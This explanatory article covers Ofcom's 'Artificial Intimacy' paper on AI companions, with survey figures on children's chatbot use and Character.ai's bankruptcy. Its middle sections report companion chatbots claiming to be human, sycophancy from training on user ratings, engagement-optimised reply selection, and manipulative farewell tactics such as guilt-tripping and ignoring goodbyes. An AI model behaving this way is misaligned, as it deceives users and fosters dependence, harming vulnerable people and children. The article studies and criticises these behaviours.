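# Ofcom's "Artificial Intimacy" discussion paper on AI companions (November 2026)

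## What Ofcom published and what an AI companion is

*Artificial Intimacy* is a discussion paper about AI companions, which are chatbots that people talk to much as they would to a friend, confidant or partner. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published it on 24 November 2026 with the subtitle *Understanding the emergence of AI companions in the digital age*. On the same day, Ofcom released survey research on how children and adults use all kinds of chatbots. Its earlier discussion papers dealt with deepfakes and AI search.

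Ofcom keeps the paper, its supporting evidence and some related resources together on one web page. The main items from that day are these:

- The discussion paper, which is analysis. Ofcom files its page under research and statistics.
- A survey of 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. The fieldwork ran in August and September 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article from an Irish online-safety education site. The evidence is self-report: children and parents answered questions about what the children do.
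- A survey of 2,081 adults, also self-report. It covered Great Britain, so it left out Northern Ireland. The sample size comes from bdnews24 (2026), a Bangladeshi news service, in a Bengali-language report on teenagers who rely on chatbots to make decisions.
- A news release, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), whose headline goes on to compare the children with "two thirds of adults". It is a summary for the press and the public.

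The headline figure counts children who had used any chatbot in the previous six months for any purpose, including homework, so it does not measure how many use AI companions. Children of the Digital Age noted that only 9% of the children who used chatbots gave company or someone to talk to as a reason, although a child who asks a chatbot how to make up with a friend may not think of that as company. A survey of this sort also cannot show whether the chatbots helped or harmed anyone.

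### Ofcom and the Online Safety Act

Parliament created Ofcom to oversee competition in telecoms and standards in broadcasting. Its remit now also covers post, radio spectrum, on-demand programmes and, most recently, online safety. Sir Ian Cheshire, who became its chair earlier in 2026, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that online safety had "totally transformed" the organisation. He said it had brought in 450 people and that the staff had spent a year and a half writing codes.

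The law behind that work is the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires providers of certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of harm to their users, especially children. Ofcom writes codes of practice on how providers can comply, and it can fine those that fail in their duties. Whether the Act covers a service depends on what the service lets people do, such as share posts or search the web, so it covers some chatbots but not others, as Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains.

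### Chatbots, assistants and companions

*Me, myself & AI* (2025), a report by Internet Matters, a British organisation that advises families on online safety, defines chatbots as computer programmes "designed to simulate conversation with a person". Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage plausibly.

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs, or that a person uses, for an ongoing social, emotional or romantic relationship. Companion services include Nomi, Kindroid and Character.ai, where people talk to fictional or imitated characters. A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot that its maker offers for many tasks, such as drafting, coding and looking things up. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most familiar example.

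The words "or that a person uses" mean that ChatGPT can count as a companion because of how someone uses it, while Nomi counts by design. Internet Matters found children turning to AI chatbots for friendship, and Children of the Digital Age gives an invented but believable case of how this can begin. A pupil asks a chatbot for help with a maths problem, finishes the exercise, and then asks the same chatbot why a friend has stopped speaking to them. A count of people who use companion products will therefore differ from a count of people who use any chatbot for company, and a rule for one group will not necessarily apply to the other. Some products are hard to classify even by design, such as My AI, a chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, where young people already talk to their friends.

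A companion product usually adds a persona, which the chatbot may keep up even when asked directly whether it is human. In *The Ticker Tape*, an essay for the Foundation for Information Policy Research, Phillips describes asking chatbots on several services this question in early November 2026. Pi replied that it was an AI. A character on Kindroid answered "I am, mostly", then told a story about time travel. On Nastia, one character answered "not quite human" and another "fully flesh and blood".

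Phillips, a law scholar at the University of Leicester, quotes single exchanges, which cannot show how often this happens. Some are also role-play. A user who opens a conversation with an Oscar Wilde character on Character.ai presumably expects it to stay in character, and it did. The Nastia reply is harder to excuse as role-play because nothing in the quoted exchange marks it as a game.

The market for these products is unsettled. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection in mid-October 2026, about six weeks before Ofcom's paper came out, with several lawsuits against it still pending. Phillips worries about what will happen to the intimate conversations it has stored, some of them with very young users, if it sells or licenses the data.

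### What a discussion paper is

Ofcom's documents differ in legal weight. A code of practice describes measures a provider can take to meet its duties under the Act. In a consultation, Ofcom proposes a code or a rule and invites responses before it decides. Ofcom uses a discussion paper to work out how a technology operates, what risks come with it and what might reduce them. A discussion paper contains no rule or formal proposal for one. The difference matters for enforcement because, as Cheshire said in evidence to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, "until you have the code you cannot measure the response against it".

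The nearest precedent is Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines*, a discussion paper published on 4 November 2025 about search tools that write an answer instead of listing links. It covers the technology, the main companies, the problems for consumers and for public service media, and the available safeguards. For evidence on users, Ofcom drew on a qualitative study of UK adults it had published two months earlier. Ofcom invited feedback on the paper by email.

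Ofcom said in a disclaimer that the paper was not formal guidance and did not require providers of AI search tools to do anything in particular. It also declined to take a view on whether any specific provider ran a regulated "search service" under the Act. Without this last reservation, readers or OpenAI might have taken it as a ruling when Ofcom gave ChatGPT as an example of an AI search chatbot on the paper's web page.

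*Artificial Intimacy* is also a discussion paper. Whether or not it repeats the 2025 wording, it cannot add to providers' duties, which come from the Act. The 2025 reservation about individual providers does not automatically apply here, because Ofcom wrote it about search tools. It is safest not to treat Ofcom's mention of a companion service in a discussion paper as a decision that the Act covers that service.

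Discussion papers can still lead to rules. Ofcom (2026) gave an example in its plan of 4 June 2026, *Ofcom's strategic approach to AI, 2026/27*. *Deepfake Defences*, its first paper on deepfakes, sorted them into those meant to demean, defraud or disinform, and set out ways to counter them. For the second, *The Attribution Toolkit*, Ofcom's technical staff tested common watermarking schemes and measured how far someone could strip the marks from images. Ofcom then used the findings to compare ways of stopping fraudulent deepfake adverts, and it says this work directly shaped its draft code on fraudulent advertising.

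A paper on companions can achieve the same result only less directly, because Ofcom can write codes only for services that the Act covers. Ofcom wrote in its December 2025 explainer that any change to its powers was a matter for government and Parliament. For companion chatbots outside the Act, ministers may therefore be more important readers of the paper than the companies are.

### How Ofcom came to the subject

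Ofcom first addressed chatbots at length in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots*, dated 8 November 2024. Ofcom said it was writing partly because of two cases. In one, an American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. In the other, users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of real people and dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, British teenagers whose deaths had drawn national attention.

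The purpose of the letter was to remind companies that the Act already applied to some generative AI services and to urge them to prepare, since the first duties would take effect that December. Ofcom listed measures from its draft codes that would help:

- a named person accountable for compliance
- moderation that takes illegal posts down quickly
- enough trained moderators
- strong age checks for the most harmful content
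- a usable complaints process

These are all sensible for a platform where people post things, but none deals with a user's attachment to a chatbot, even though the first case in the letter involved such an attachment.

By 18 December 2025, when it published its explainer, Ofcom was responding to reports that chatbots had encouraged people to harm themselves or take their own lives. It listed conversation for its own sake among the ordinary uses of chatbots, alongside work and study. It also acknowledged that some chatbots fell outside the Act, and said it was supporting the government as ministers considered changes.

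Within weeks, in January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Novi Ltd, the provider of an AI character companion, had age checks strong enough to keep children away from pornography. The investigation did not cover whether users had come to depend on the characters. According to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026), a report from a British society for technology law, the service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK.

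Ofcom's researchers were meanwhile coming across AI companionship in their general work on media habits. Ofcom has a duty to promote and research media literacy, and it tracks adults' media use every year. In April 2026 it included AI companionship in the headline of its announcement, *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026).

In the plan of 4 June 2026, Ofcom committed to "examine the implications of so-called 'AI companions' for online safety". The quotation marks around the term suggest that Ofcom did not yet regard it as settled. It acknowledged concerns that such products could encourage unhealthy relationships and "create harmful dependencies". These concerns differ from the one in the 2024 letter because dependence may develop over hundreds of messages without any illegal post for a moderator to take down.

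In the same plan, Ofcom paired the study with research on trust in chatbots. It had noticed that users, companies and institutions tend to anthropomorphise these systems, describing or treating them as if they had human qualities. It wanted to learn how such language affects people's trust in AI and their understanding of it. Ofcom also restated its general "bias against intervention" and its willingness to act promptly where it must. It was also preparing for new powers under legislation Parliament had recently passed.

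Ofcom was still running its own tests of chatbots when *Artificial Intimacy* appeared. It had announced in its *Transparency notice* (2026), dated 22 June, that staff would open accounts on services including ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and Talkie, an app for chatting with characters. Staff would pose as fictional users, some aged 13 to 17 and some adult, and record how sign-up works, what safety controls exist and how each chatbot responds to prompts. Unlike the November 2026 surveys, which rely on what people remember and choose to report, these tests will capture the chatbots' actual replies. Ofcom expected to finish them by the end of 2026 and publish the findings shortly afterwards.

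## The paper's argument and how companion services work

On its web page for *Artificial Intimacy*, Ofcom says its work on AI companions covers how people in the UK engage with them and what this could mean for online safety. In the accompanying news release, Ofcom wrote that both children and adults were turning to chatbots for companionship.

Ofcom also warned that these increasingly common tools can create risks, bdnews24 reported. According to the site Children of the Digital Age, "Artificial Intimacy" says the risks extend beyond individual harmful messages. The site itself explains that a chatbot can seem attentive, adapt to earlier conversations and offer reassurance, and that the trouble may come from how the exchange develops over time rather than from any one response. This fits the concern about dependence in Ofcom's June 2026 plan. A provider that checks each reply separately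 may well catch instructions for self-harm or sexual messages to a child, but it will miss a user's growing reliance on the chatbot.

### A problem that no single reply contains

Children of the Digital Age gives the example of a child who repeatedly asks a chatbot to settle disagreements with friends. Suppose a 12-year-old tells the chatbot that her best friend left her out of a cinema trip, and asks who was in the wrong. The chatbot replies that being left out hurts, that she did nothing wrong, and that she could tell her friend how she feels. A sensible adult might have given the same answer. After another quarrel two weeks later, she asks again. By the end of term, she is pasting in all her friends' messages and asking what to write back before she replies.

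Every reply in this story could be kind and free of prohibited material. But the chatbot has only her account, so if it always sympathises with her, it ends up always blaming her friends. A parent or another friend might know that she started the last argument.

A log of the conversations would show some of this, but not whether she also talks to her mother or what she does after closing the app. Another child might send almost the same messages to rehearse an apology and then make it in person. A provider that capped the number of questions about friends would interrupt both children.

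Children of the Digital Age concludes that safety tests should cover extended conversations as well as individual responses. For instance, testers should check whether a service recognises repeated requests for reassurance and encourages the child to seek support from people. The site adds that researchers still need to establish how often such patterns occur and what effects they have. Discussing a European proposal, Roeingh (2026) similarly asks in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* how a provider can test for harm that may emerge only over time.

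A partial solution is to test only the chatbot's behaviour. Testers could script a fictional 12-year-old who brings forty quarrels to the chatbot over several simulated months. They could count how often it takes her side, asks what the friend might say, or suggests talking to someone. This would show whether the product encourages reliance, but finding out whether real children come to rely on it would require studies of real users.

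### Kinds of companion service

*Artificial Intimacy* covers a varied market. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), a study of companion platforms and their traffic, separates websites for romantic and sexual companionship from mixed-use services, which combine romance with coaching, mental health and personal support. In the UK, the romantic and sexual sites received 44% of all visits to companion platforms, compared with 30% worldwide. Their users spent less time per session than users of mixed-use services and came back less often. If dependence grows with long and repeated use, it may not be most common on the sites with the most explicit content.

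The same study estimated that companion sites received between 46 million and 91 million visits a month from the UK, and put Instagram's figure for early 2025 at 67.3 million. These figures count visits rather than people, so someone who opens a companion site three times a day adds about 90 a month. Most people also use Instagram through its app, so if the study counted only website visits, the comparison overstates the relative popularity of companion sites. The average session on companion platforms worldwide lasted three and a half minutes, which is not a sign of deep attachment in the typical visitor, though a minority may still talk for hours.

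Some analysts doubt that "companion" is a useful category. *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), from Virginia's Division of Legislative Services, finds no meaningful policy distinction between AI companions and chatbots that people happen to use for companionship. On this view, the risks come from the language model and from design features such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Both can be present in a companion app such as Replika or a general-purpose chatbot such as Gemini.

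This is right about the model, since a company can build an AI girlfriend or a tax adviser on the same one, but it is less convincing about design. Companion products often add a character with feelings for the user, send unprompted messages and charge for greater intimacy. A rule about those features would affect Replika far more than a coding assistant. One option is to define the category by behaviour. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* describes a recommended practice that IEEE, an engineering standards body, published in June 2026. The practice covers general-purpose AI that emulates empathy to build a relationship with the user, whether the seller markets it as a companion, an assistant or a co-pilot.

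### How a companion produces a reply

An AI companion is built on a large language model. The model takes a stretch of text and calculates the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The model's training text includes novels, film scripts and forum posts, so it can continue declarations of love as well as recipes.

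The model itself does not change between one message and the next. Each time the user writes something, the service assembles a fresh document for the model to continue. Suppose that Sam writes "It went badly" to a companion named Ada. The document might contain, in this order:

- the company's general instructions, such as a list of forbidden topics
- a description of Ada, with her age, her job, her sense of humour and her fondness for Sam
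- saved notes about Sam, including that he had a job interview this morning
- the latest part of their conversation
- Sam's new message

The model is likely to continue with a reply in which Ada says she is sorry and asks what happened at the interview. To Sam, it looks as though Ada remembered and cared. The service created this impression by including the right note in the text it gave to a model that writes well.

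The description of Ada is the persona. The company or the user writes it, and a few lines are enough to make the same model shy, sarcastic or devoted. Ada doesn't have bad days, need sleep or have a boyfriend unless somebody writes that into the document. This is part of the appeal, but it also makes a companion poor practice for friendships in which the other person wants something too.

Memory takes more engineering. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and months of conversation may exceed that limit. Developers therefore use software that turns conversations into short notes and stores them in a database. When a new message arrives, the software searches for relevant notes and copies them into the document. The companion can then ask about a sister's wedding three months after the user mentioned it, but if the search fails, it can forget a dead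 parent's name. The company may keep the full transcripts as well as the notes.

Voice and appearance usually come from separate software. A speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, and a synthesiser reads the reply aloud in a chosen voice. Some newer models process sound directly, so the reply can reflect a tremor or a laugh in the user's voice as well as the words. An avatar, either a picture or an animated figure, gives the character a face. These features don't make the underlying model more capable, but a voice that answers within a second makes it easier to treat the character as a person.

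A law clinic at Sciences Po tested Replika, Character.ai and Snapchat's My AI for *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report produced in partnership with the European consumer organisation BEUC. The report identifies memory, "affective mirroring", human-like design and constant availability as the features that create persistent, relationship-like engagement. In affective mirroring, the chatbot matches its replies to the user's mood, for example by answering a gloomy message gently.

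### Characters that claim to be human

The way a service assembles its replies helps explain why some characters told Phillips they were human. In five of the eight replies she quotes, the character said it was human, with varying degrees of qualification. One Character.ai character said it felt "otherworldly" because of time travel. If a persona describes a woman who travels through time, "yes" is the natural continuation when someone asks whether she is human.

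The exchange on Nomi is more troubling because it would have left a confused user no clearer about whether the character was human. Phillips asked, in her own account, whether "we" are human, a wording that invites a philosophical answer. The character said it definitely thought it was human, with thoughts and feelings like everyone else. She then asked whether anyone on the platform was AI. The character replied that it knew it was a Nomi, but could not say whether it was truly an AI or a program that mimicked human behaviour.

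A company can use the general instructions to tell the model to drop the persona whenever a user sincerely asks whether it is human. But sincerity is hard to judge, because a person playing a detective story may ask a suspect whether he is human, and a lonely 13-year-old may type the same words in earnest. A permanent notice on the screen avoids the need to tell them apart, although people can learn to ignore a notice they see every day.

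In four of the eight replies, the character also asked Phillips why she wanted to know. One of those replies came from Pi, which had just told her plainly that it was an AI. Ending a reply with a question is ordinary good manners in conversation, and it also gives the user a reason to send another message.

### Training on what users like

A newly trained language model continues text and has no particular tendency to please. Developers then train it further on people's judgments. Usually, people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer adjusts the language model so that its replies get higher scores from the reward model.

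People often choose well, and this training is a large part of why chatbots are useful. But people also tend to like replies that agree with them, so the reward model can learn to score agreement highly. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

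A sycophantic chatbot tells the 12-year-old that her friends are being unfair. She likes the answer and gives it a thumbs-up. The company may use her rating to train the next version, which could make the chatbot more sycophantic without anyone intending it. The ODI, a British institute that works on data and AI, makes a related argument about AI search tools, warning that training for helpfulness can override a model's safety guardrails even in normal use. It also notes that no regulator has issued specific guidance on sycophancy as a separate risk.

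A companion company can also train directly on engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes how researchers at Chai, a companion app, did this. They built a reward model from signals the app collected automatically as people used it. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and the system discarded the low-scoring ones. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and increased user retention by more than 30%.

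Conversations may be longer because they are better, but measuring their length doesn't show whether that is the reason. A reply that keeps someone talking because it is funny gets the same score as one that does so by making them anxious.

Phillips and her co-authors go further and argue that companion services amount to non-consensual experimentation on people. Kentucky's attorney general makes a similar allegation in a lawsuit against Character.ai, describing the service as an "ill-planned, uncontrolled experiment" on the state's residents. California's attorney general made a comparable claim against OpenAI in a lawsuit of 16 November 2026. No court has yet upheld these allegations. Chai's test was an experiment in the ordinary sense, as are the tests shops run on the colour of a checkout button. The argument for treating companions differently has to rest on what the company varies,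 which here is how something a user may regard as a friend talks to them.

### Notifications and goodbyes

A companion app can also start conversations, using an ordinary timer. If a user has been silent for a day, for example, the software prompts the model to write a short message in character and sends it as a phone notification. Many apps send reminders, but a language-learning app reminds users about a lesson, whereas a companion app can send a message in which the character says it misses the user.

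The best-known research on how companions keep people talking is about the moment when they try to stop. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues reported it in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.ai, and classified what the chatbot wrote back. In more than a third of the exchanges the reply used at least one of six tactics:

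- suggesting that the user was leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user would miss, such as a secret or a photograph
- implying that the chatbot would suffer if the user left
- pressing the user to answer a question first
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
- describing the character physically holding the user back

One of the six apps, a wellbeing service named Flourish, used none of them, so a companion built on a language model can avoid the behaviour.

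The researchers then ran four experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Participants chatted with a companion and said goodbye, and it replied with either a neutral farewell or a manipulative one. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity about what the chatbot was hinting at, or out of anger at its tone, rather than because they enjoyed the chat. Some of the tactics, especially the needy and controlling ones, also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app.

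The figure of 14 times is the top of a range, and the baseline is low because hardly anyone keeps typing after an ordinary "bye". The participants had also only just met the chatbot. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year might find guilt much harder to resist, or might have learned to ignore it, and we cannot tell which from these experiments.

The study also does not establish that the companies wrote these replies into their products. A model trained on many romantic novels can produce clingy replies without being instructed to. But a company that selects replies for conversation length, as Chai did, would tend to keep the clingy ones. A check on single messages would pass most of them, since a message like "You're leaving already?" is not prohibited.

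### How companion services make money

Each reply costs money to compute, so a very talkative user on a flat subscription can cost the company more than they pay. Companion companies therefore need something to sell besides conversation. Common products include better memory, voice calls, pictures of the character, and romantic or sexual role-play. Requests for payment can become part of the relationship, as when a free user reaches an affectionate moment and has to pay to see the next message.

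*AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, counted 276 dark patterns in five of the most popular companion apps. Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. The researchers also found 171 instances of anthropomorphism and 55 examples of stereotyping or erotic content. They judged that the likely intention was to maximise engagement, encourage people to disclose personal information and promote paid features.

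"Likely" is a fair word because an app's design is only indirect evidence of what its maker intended. The totals also depend on how finely the researchers divided up what they saw, and they don't measure how often a typical user meets a dark pattern. Even so, an average of 55 dark patterns per app is hard to explain as carelessness.

Advertising is another possible source of income. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026) argues against accepting adverts in companion apps as normal. It treats conversation with a companion as a distinct setting, in which people expect intimacy, trust and validation. People can see that an advert beside a search result is an advert, but if Ada mentions a brand of sleeping tablet after Sam has told her about his insomnia, he may take it as advice from someone who knows him. The company would also know about his insomnia, and advertisers pay more for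 that sort of knowledge.

### Character.ai's bankruptcy and its users' conversations

On 12 October 2026 Character.ai filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, an American procedure in which a company keeps operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* confirmed the filing the next day. A CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), also confirmed it. The company had faced many claims that its app contributed to mental health problems and suicides among teenagers.

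Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company blamed its trouble on high costs and on possible liabilities from litigation and "regulatory engagement". Character.ai also described its user base as large and engaged, and its kind of entertainment as costly to develop. It could not bring in enough cash to continue in its present form, and revenue from its engaged users evidently did not cover its computing costs.

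When a company is failing, the information its users gave it may be among its most valuable assets. Phillips worries that Character.ai's stored conversations could be sold. She compares the company with 23andMe, which sold DNA tests by post, suffered a data breach and later filed for the same kind of bankruptcy. In earlier research, she reviewed 71 contracts from companies selling health-related DNA tests and found that they commonly included terms that could be challenged as unfair.

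People cannot change their DNA profile, which also reveals something about their relatives, whereas a year of conversations with a companion may contain their fears, sexual fantasies and plans, along with other people's secrets. When the 12-year-old pastes in her friends' messages, the company stores the words of children who have never used the service.

Character.ai told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that its privacy policy still applied and its data practices had not changed. It also reminded them that they could delete their accounts or export their data. A buyer might keep the present owner's practices, or might want the conversations for training models or advertising.

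American bankruptcy law offers some protection. If a company's privacy policy forbids sharing personal data, the company can sell the data only on terms consistent with the policy, or after the court has appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman and approved the sale. The court in the 23andMe case appointed an ombudsman. But many privacy policies allow a transfer to whoever buys the business, which leaves users with much less protection. Deletion can remove a stored transcript, but it does not undo any training a company has already done with the text.

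Not every deal includes users' conversations. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.ai's intellectual property, CBS News reported. Such a licence might cover software and designs but no users' chats. Selling the whole company is the larger risk to privacy, because a buyer would normally want the databases too.

Character.ai expected to complete the sale by the end of November or perhaps early December 2026. If no buyer made an offer that would keep the platform going, it planned to wind the service down, and users would lose their characters. Those who had exported their data could try giving the old conversations to another company's model, which might produce a fair imitation. In the meantime, subscriptions remained active and the company continued to bill for them.

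## What Ofcom's survey of children found

Ofcom's survey of 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17 and their parents found that 81% of the children had used an AI chatbot in the previous six months. Just over half of these children used chatbots to ask questions or explore their interests, and about as many used them for schoolwork. Only 9% said they used one for company or to have someone to talk to.

### The results and their bases

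The 81% is a share of all the children surveyed. Children of the Digital Age describes this group more exactly as children who use the internet. The figures for how often and why children use chatbots are shares of chatbot users only. bdnews24 reported the figures for daily use, weekly use and asking questions.

The table shows these results as approximate numbers of children and as shares of the whole sample, assuming that all 2,004 children use the internet, which must be nearly true at these ages.

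| Result | Share of chatbot users | Approximate number of children | Share of all 2,004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a chatbot in the previous six months | 100% | 1,620 | 81% |
| Use one daily | 35% | 570 | 28% |
| Use one weekly | 82% | 1,330 | 66% |
| Ask questions or explore interests | 54% | 880 | 44% |
| Schoolwork or homework | 53% | 860 | 43% |
| Company or someone to talk to | 9% | 146 | 7% |

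The daily and weekly figures add up to more than 100%, so the weekly figure must include the daily users. The remaining 18% of users, nearly 300 children, use a chatbot less than once a week. Some of them may have tried one only once, in the spring.

Children could give more than one reason, so the 9% may overlap with the children doing homework. The 9% may also include children who don't use companion apps. The one-point gap between asking questions and schoolwork is too small to show which is more common.

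### How Ofcom ran the survey

Press accounts give the survey's size and dates and the children's ages, but not which agency carried it out or how it recruited the children, weighted their answers and worded the questions. Ofcom puts these details in technical reports. The one for a different study, Ofcom's *Understanding children's experiences of using online communities*, describes an online form that the company Walr scripted for fieldwork in November 2025. Ofcom may have used a similar method in 2026, but the earlier study does not show how it recruited these 2,004 children.

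Children's answers to a question about company can depend a good deal on how the survey is done. Researchers usually reach children through their parents, and a younger child may fill in the form with a parent present. A 13-year-old with an AI boyfriend is unlikely to say she uses AI for company while her father is helping her with the survey. Recruitment can also inflate the results. If the agency used an online panel, for example, the parents who signed up might be keener on technology than most, and so might their children.

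The coverage focuses on what children said about themselves and omits the parents' answers. Children's answers are probably the better measure of use. Galissaire's *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (2026) reports a French survey from June 2026 in which 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used generative AI at least weekly, while parents estimated 26%.

The season may also have affected the answers. The fieldwork ran in August and September, much of which falls in the school holidays, when children have less homework and more free time. The six-month period went back to February or March, so the schoolwork figure should still include exam revision. The daily figure is harder to interpret, because a child who used ChatGPT every day in May might have used it only twice in August. Ofcom's *Children's Online Insights Panel* (2026), a year-long study of a small group of children,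 notes that exams and term dates may have changed how much time those children spent online.

### Which ages the 81% covers

*Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, a report from the telecoms trade news service Telecompaper, gives the 81% figure for children aged 11 to 17. This is almost certainly a mistake. The same report gives the 9% figure for users aged 8 to 17, and bdnews24 gives that age range for the 81% figure too, as do Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) and the site's earlier article on the survey.

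The 81% figure is also unlikely to be right for both age ranges, because chatbot use tends to rise with age. Children of the Digital Age cites an Irish survey by the charity CyberSafeKids in which 55% of primary pupils aged 8 to 12 used chatbots, compared with 76% of secondary pupils aged 12 to 15. If 81% of UK children aged 11 to 17 used them but only 60% of those aged 8 to 10 did, the figure for the whole sample would be about 75%, assuming equal numbers at each age. Ofcom would be unlikely to describe that as "eight in 10", as its headline does.

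The Irish figures are also a reason not to apply the 81% to any particular child. The 81% is an average over ten school years, from pupils who have only recently learned to write a paragraph to those applying to university. The figure is probably well below 81% for the youngest children and above it for the oldest. The press accounts give no breakdown by sex, and none by age apart from a result on role-play among teenagers.

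### How many children use chatbots for company

The 9% represents a fairly small number of children. Of the 2,004 surveyed, 81% (about 1,620) used chatbots, and 9% of those is about 146 children, or roughly 7% of the whole sample. The UK has about eight million children aged 8 to 17, so the same share of them would be somewhat under 600,000.

Rounding alone adds some uncertainty. A published figure of 9% could be anything from 8.5% to 9.5%, which is between 138 and 154 children.

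Chance adds more. If Ofcom had drawn its sample completely at random, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error would apply:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the share who gave the answer and *n* is the number of children who could have given it. With *p* at 0.09 and *n* at 1,620, the margin is about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, so the range is 7.6% to 10.4%. If Ofcom repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95% of the ranges it calculated this way would contain the true figure.

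The real margin is probably wider, partly because of weighting. If too few 17-year-old boys take part, for example, an agency will usually count each one as more than one person so that the sample matches the population. The result then depends more on which boys happened to answer.

Statisticians describe the precision lost through weighting as a smaller "effective" sample. Its size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, so it equals the real sample size if all the weights are equal. If weighting reduced the 1,620 users to an effective 1,000, the margin of error on the 9% figure would grow from 1.4 points to 1.8.

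That is still a modest margin. The formula accounts only for chance error, and other errors could be much larger. If children hide this use from a parent in the room, a survey of 20,000 children will understate it just as badly as a survey of 2,000. If recruitment misses the loneliest children, a larger panel will miss them too.

Splitting the 146 children into smaller groups would give unreliable results even with perfect sampling. If half of them were girls, for instance, the margin of error for girls would be about eight percentage points either way. Any claim about lonely boys or lonely girls would need a much larger survey.

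### Role-play among teenagers

Children of the Digital Age's *Do Children Really Understand That AI Cannot Feel?* (2026) reports that 35% of recent chatbot users aged 13 to 17 had role-played with a chatbot at some point. bdnews24 describes the result as just over a third of teenagers, omitting that it covers only recent chatbot users. The share of users who talk to a chatbot daily is also 35%, but that figure comes from a different question and covers a wider age range.

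If half the sample was aged 13 to 17 and 81% of that group used chatbots, Ofcom surveyed about 810 teenage chatbot users, of whom about 280 (35%) had role-played. The margin of error on the 35% would then be at least 3.3 percentage points. More than 81% of teenagers probably use chatbots, so the actual number of role-players may be higher.

The 35% counts use "at some point", a looser test than the six months Ofcom used for the 81%. It would include a 17-year-old who asked a chatbot to talk like a pirate when she was 14, a pupil practising Spanish with a chatbot that plays a waiter, and someone who has spent every evening since Easter with an AI girlfriend. Ofcom's discussion paper is about the last sort of use, and the 35% doesn't show how common that is.

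According to bdnews24, the role-play included asking the chatbot to behave like a person and to make decisions. The outlet also claims in its headline that teenagers now rely on AI chatbots to make decisions, which does not follow. A teenager might ask a chatbot to play a dragon and decide whether to open the castle gate, or to play her best friend and decide whether she should leave her boyfriend. The second would be a reason for concern. The Bengali report is presumably translated from English, so its wording is a poor guide to which kind of decision Ofcom meant.

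### Support, company and attachment

Ofcom also found that 69% of UK chatbot users aged 8 to 17 felt supported by their chatbot, according to Children of the Digital Age, which cites the discussion paper. If the figure comes from the same survey, it represents about 1,120 children, nearly eight times as many as gave company as a reason for using one.

The two results are compatible because "supported" can describe both a child who is relieved to get a patient fourth explanation of long division and a child who feels that nobody else is on her side. A 2025 Internet Matters survey worded the question differently and got another answer. In that survey, 35% of child users said that talking to a chatbot was like talking to a friend, though a child can find a chatbot friendly without seeking friendship from it.

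Children's beliefs about chatbots may also affect what they mean by support. Children of the Digital Age describes a study of German primary school children by Antonia Rosada and Nicole Krämer, which found that most believed the chatbot wanted to help them but were less confident that it could keep a secret. Children who think this way might report feeling supported while keeping their more private worries to themselves.

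The 9% could understate companionship if some children put personal conversations under another heading. If one in ten of the roughly 880 children who ask questions or explore interests were really looking for comfort, and none of them ticked the box for company, adding these 88 would raise the total from 146 to 234, or 14% of users. The one in ten is invented, but it shows how much a fairly small amount of mislabelling could change the result.

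The figure could also be too high. Some of the 146 may have chatted to Snapchat's My AI once, out of boredom, and never again. When a child gives company as a reason, we can't tell how often they seek it from a chatbot or how much it matters to them.

To measure attachment, Ofcom would need to ask other questions, such as whether a child turns to the chatbot first when upset or would be distressed to lose it. Harm is even harder to establish. If the 146 children turned out to be lonelier than the rest, talking to a chatbot might have made them lonelier, or they might have been lonely before they started. Researchers would have to follow the same children over time, or run an experiment, to find out which.

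### Comparison with Ofcom's earlier research

In May 2026 Ofcom reported that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 said they had used AI tools, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms* (2026). Some of the 25-point difference between this figure and the later 81% is probably real growth, but the questions were different, and Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) drew on several separate research programmes. "AI tools" should be the broader term, since it includes image generators, but a child who uses My AI may think of it as just part of Snapchat.

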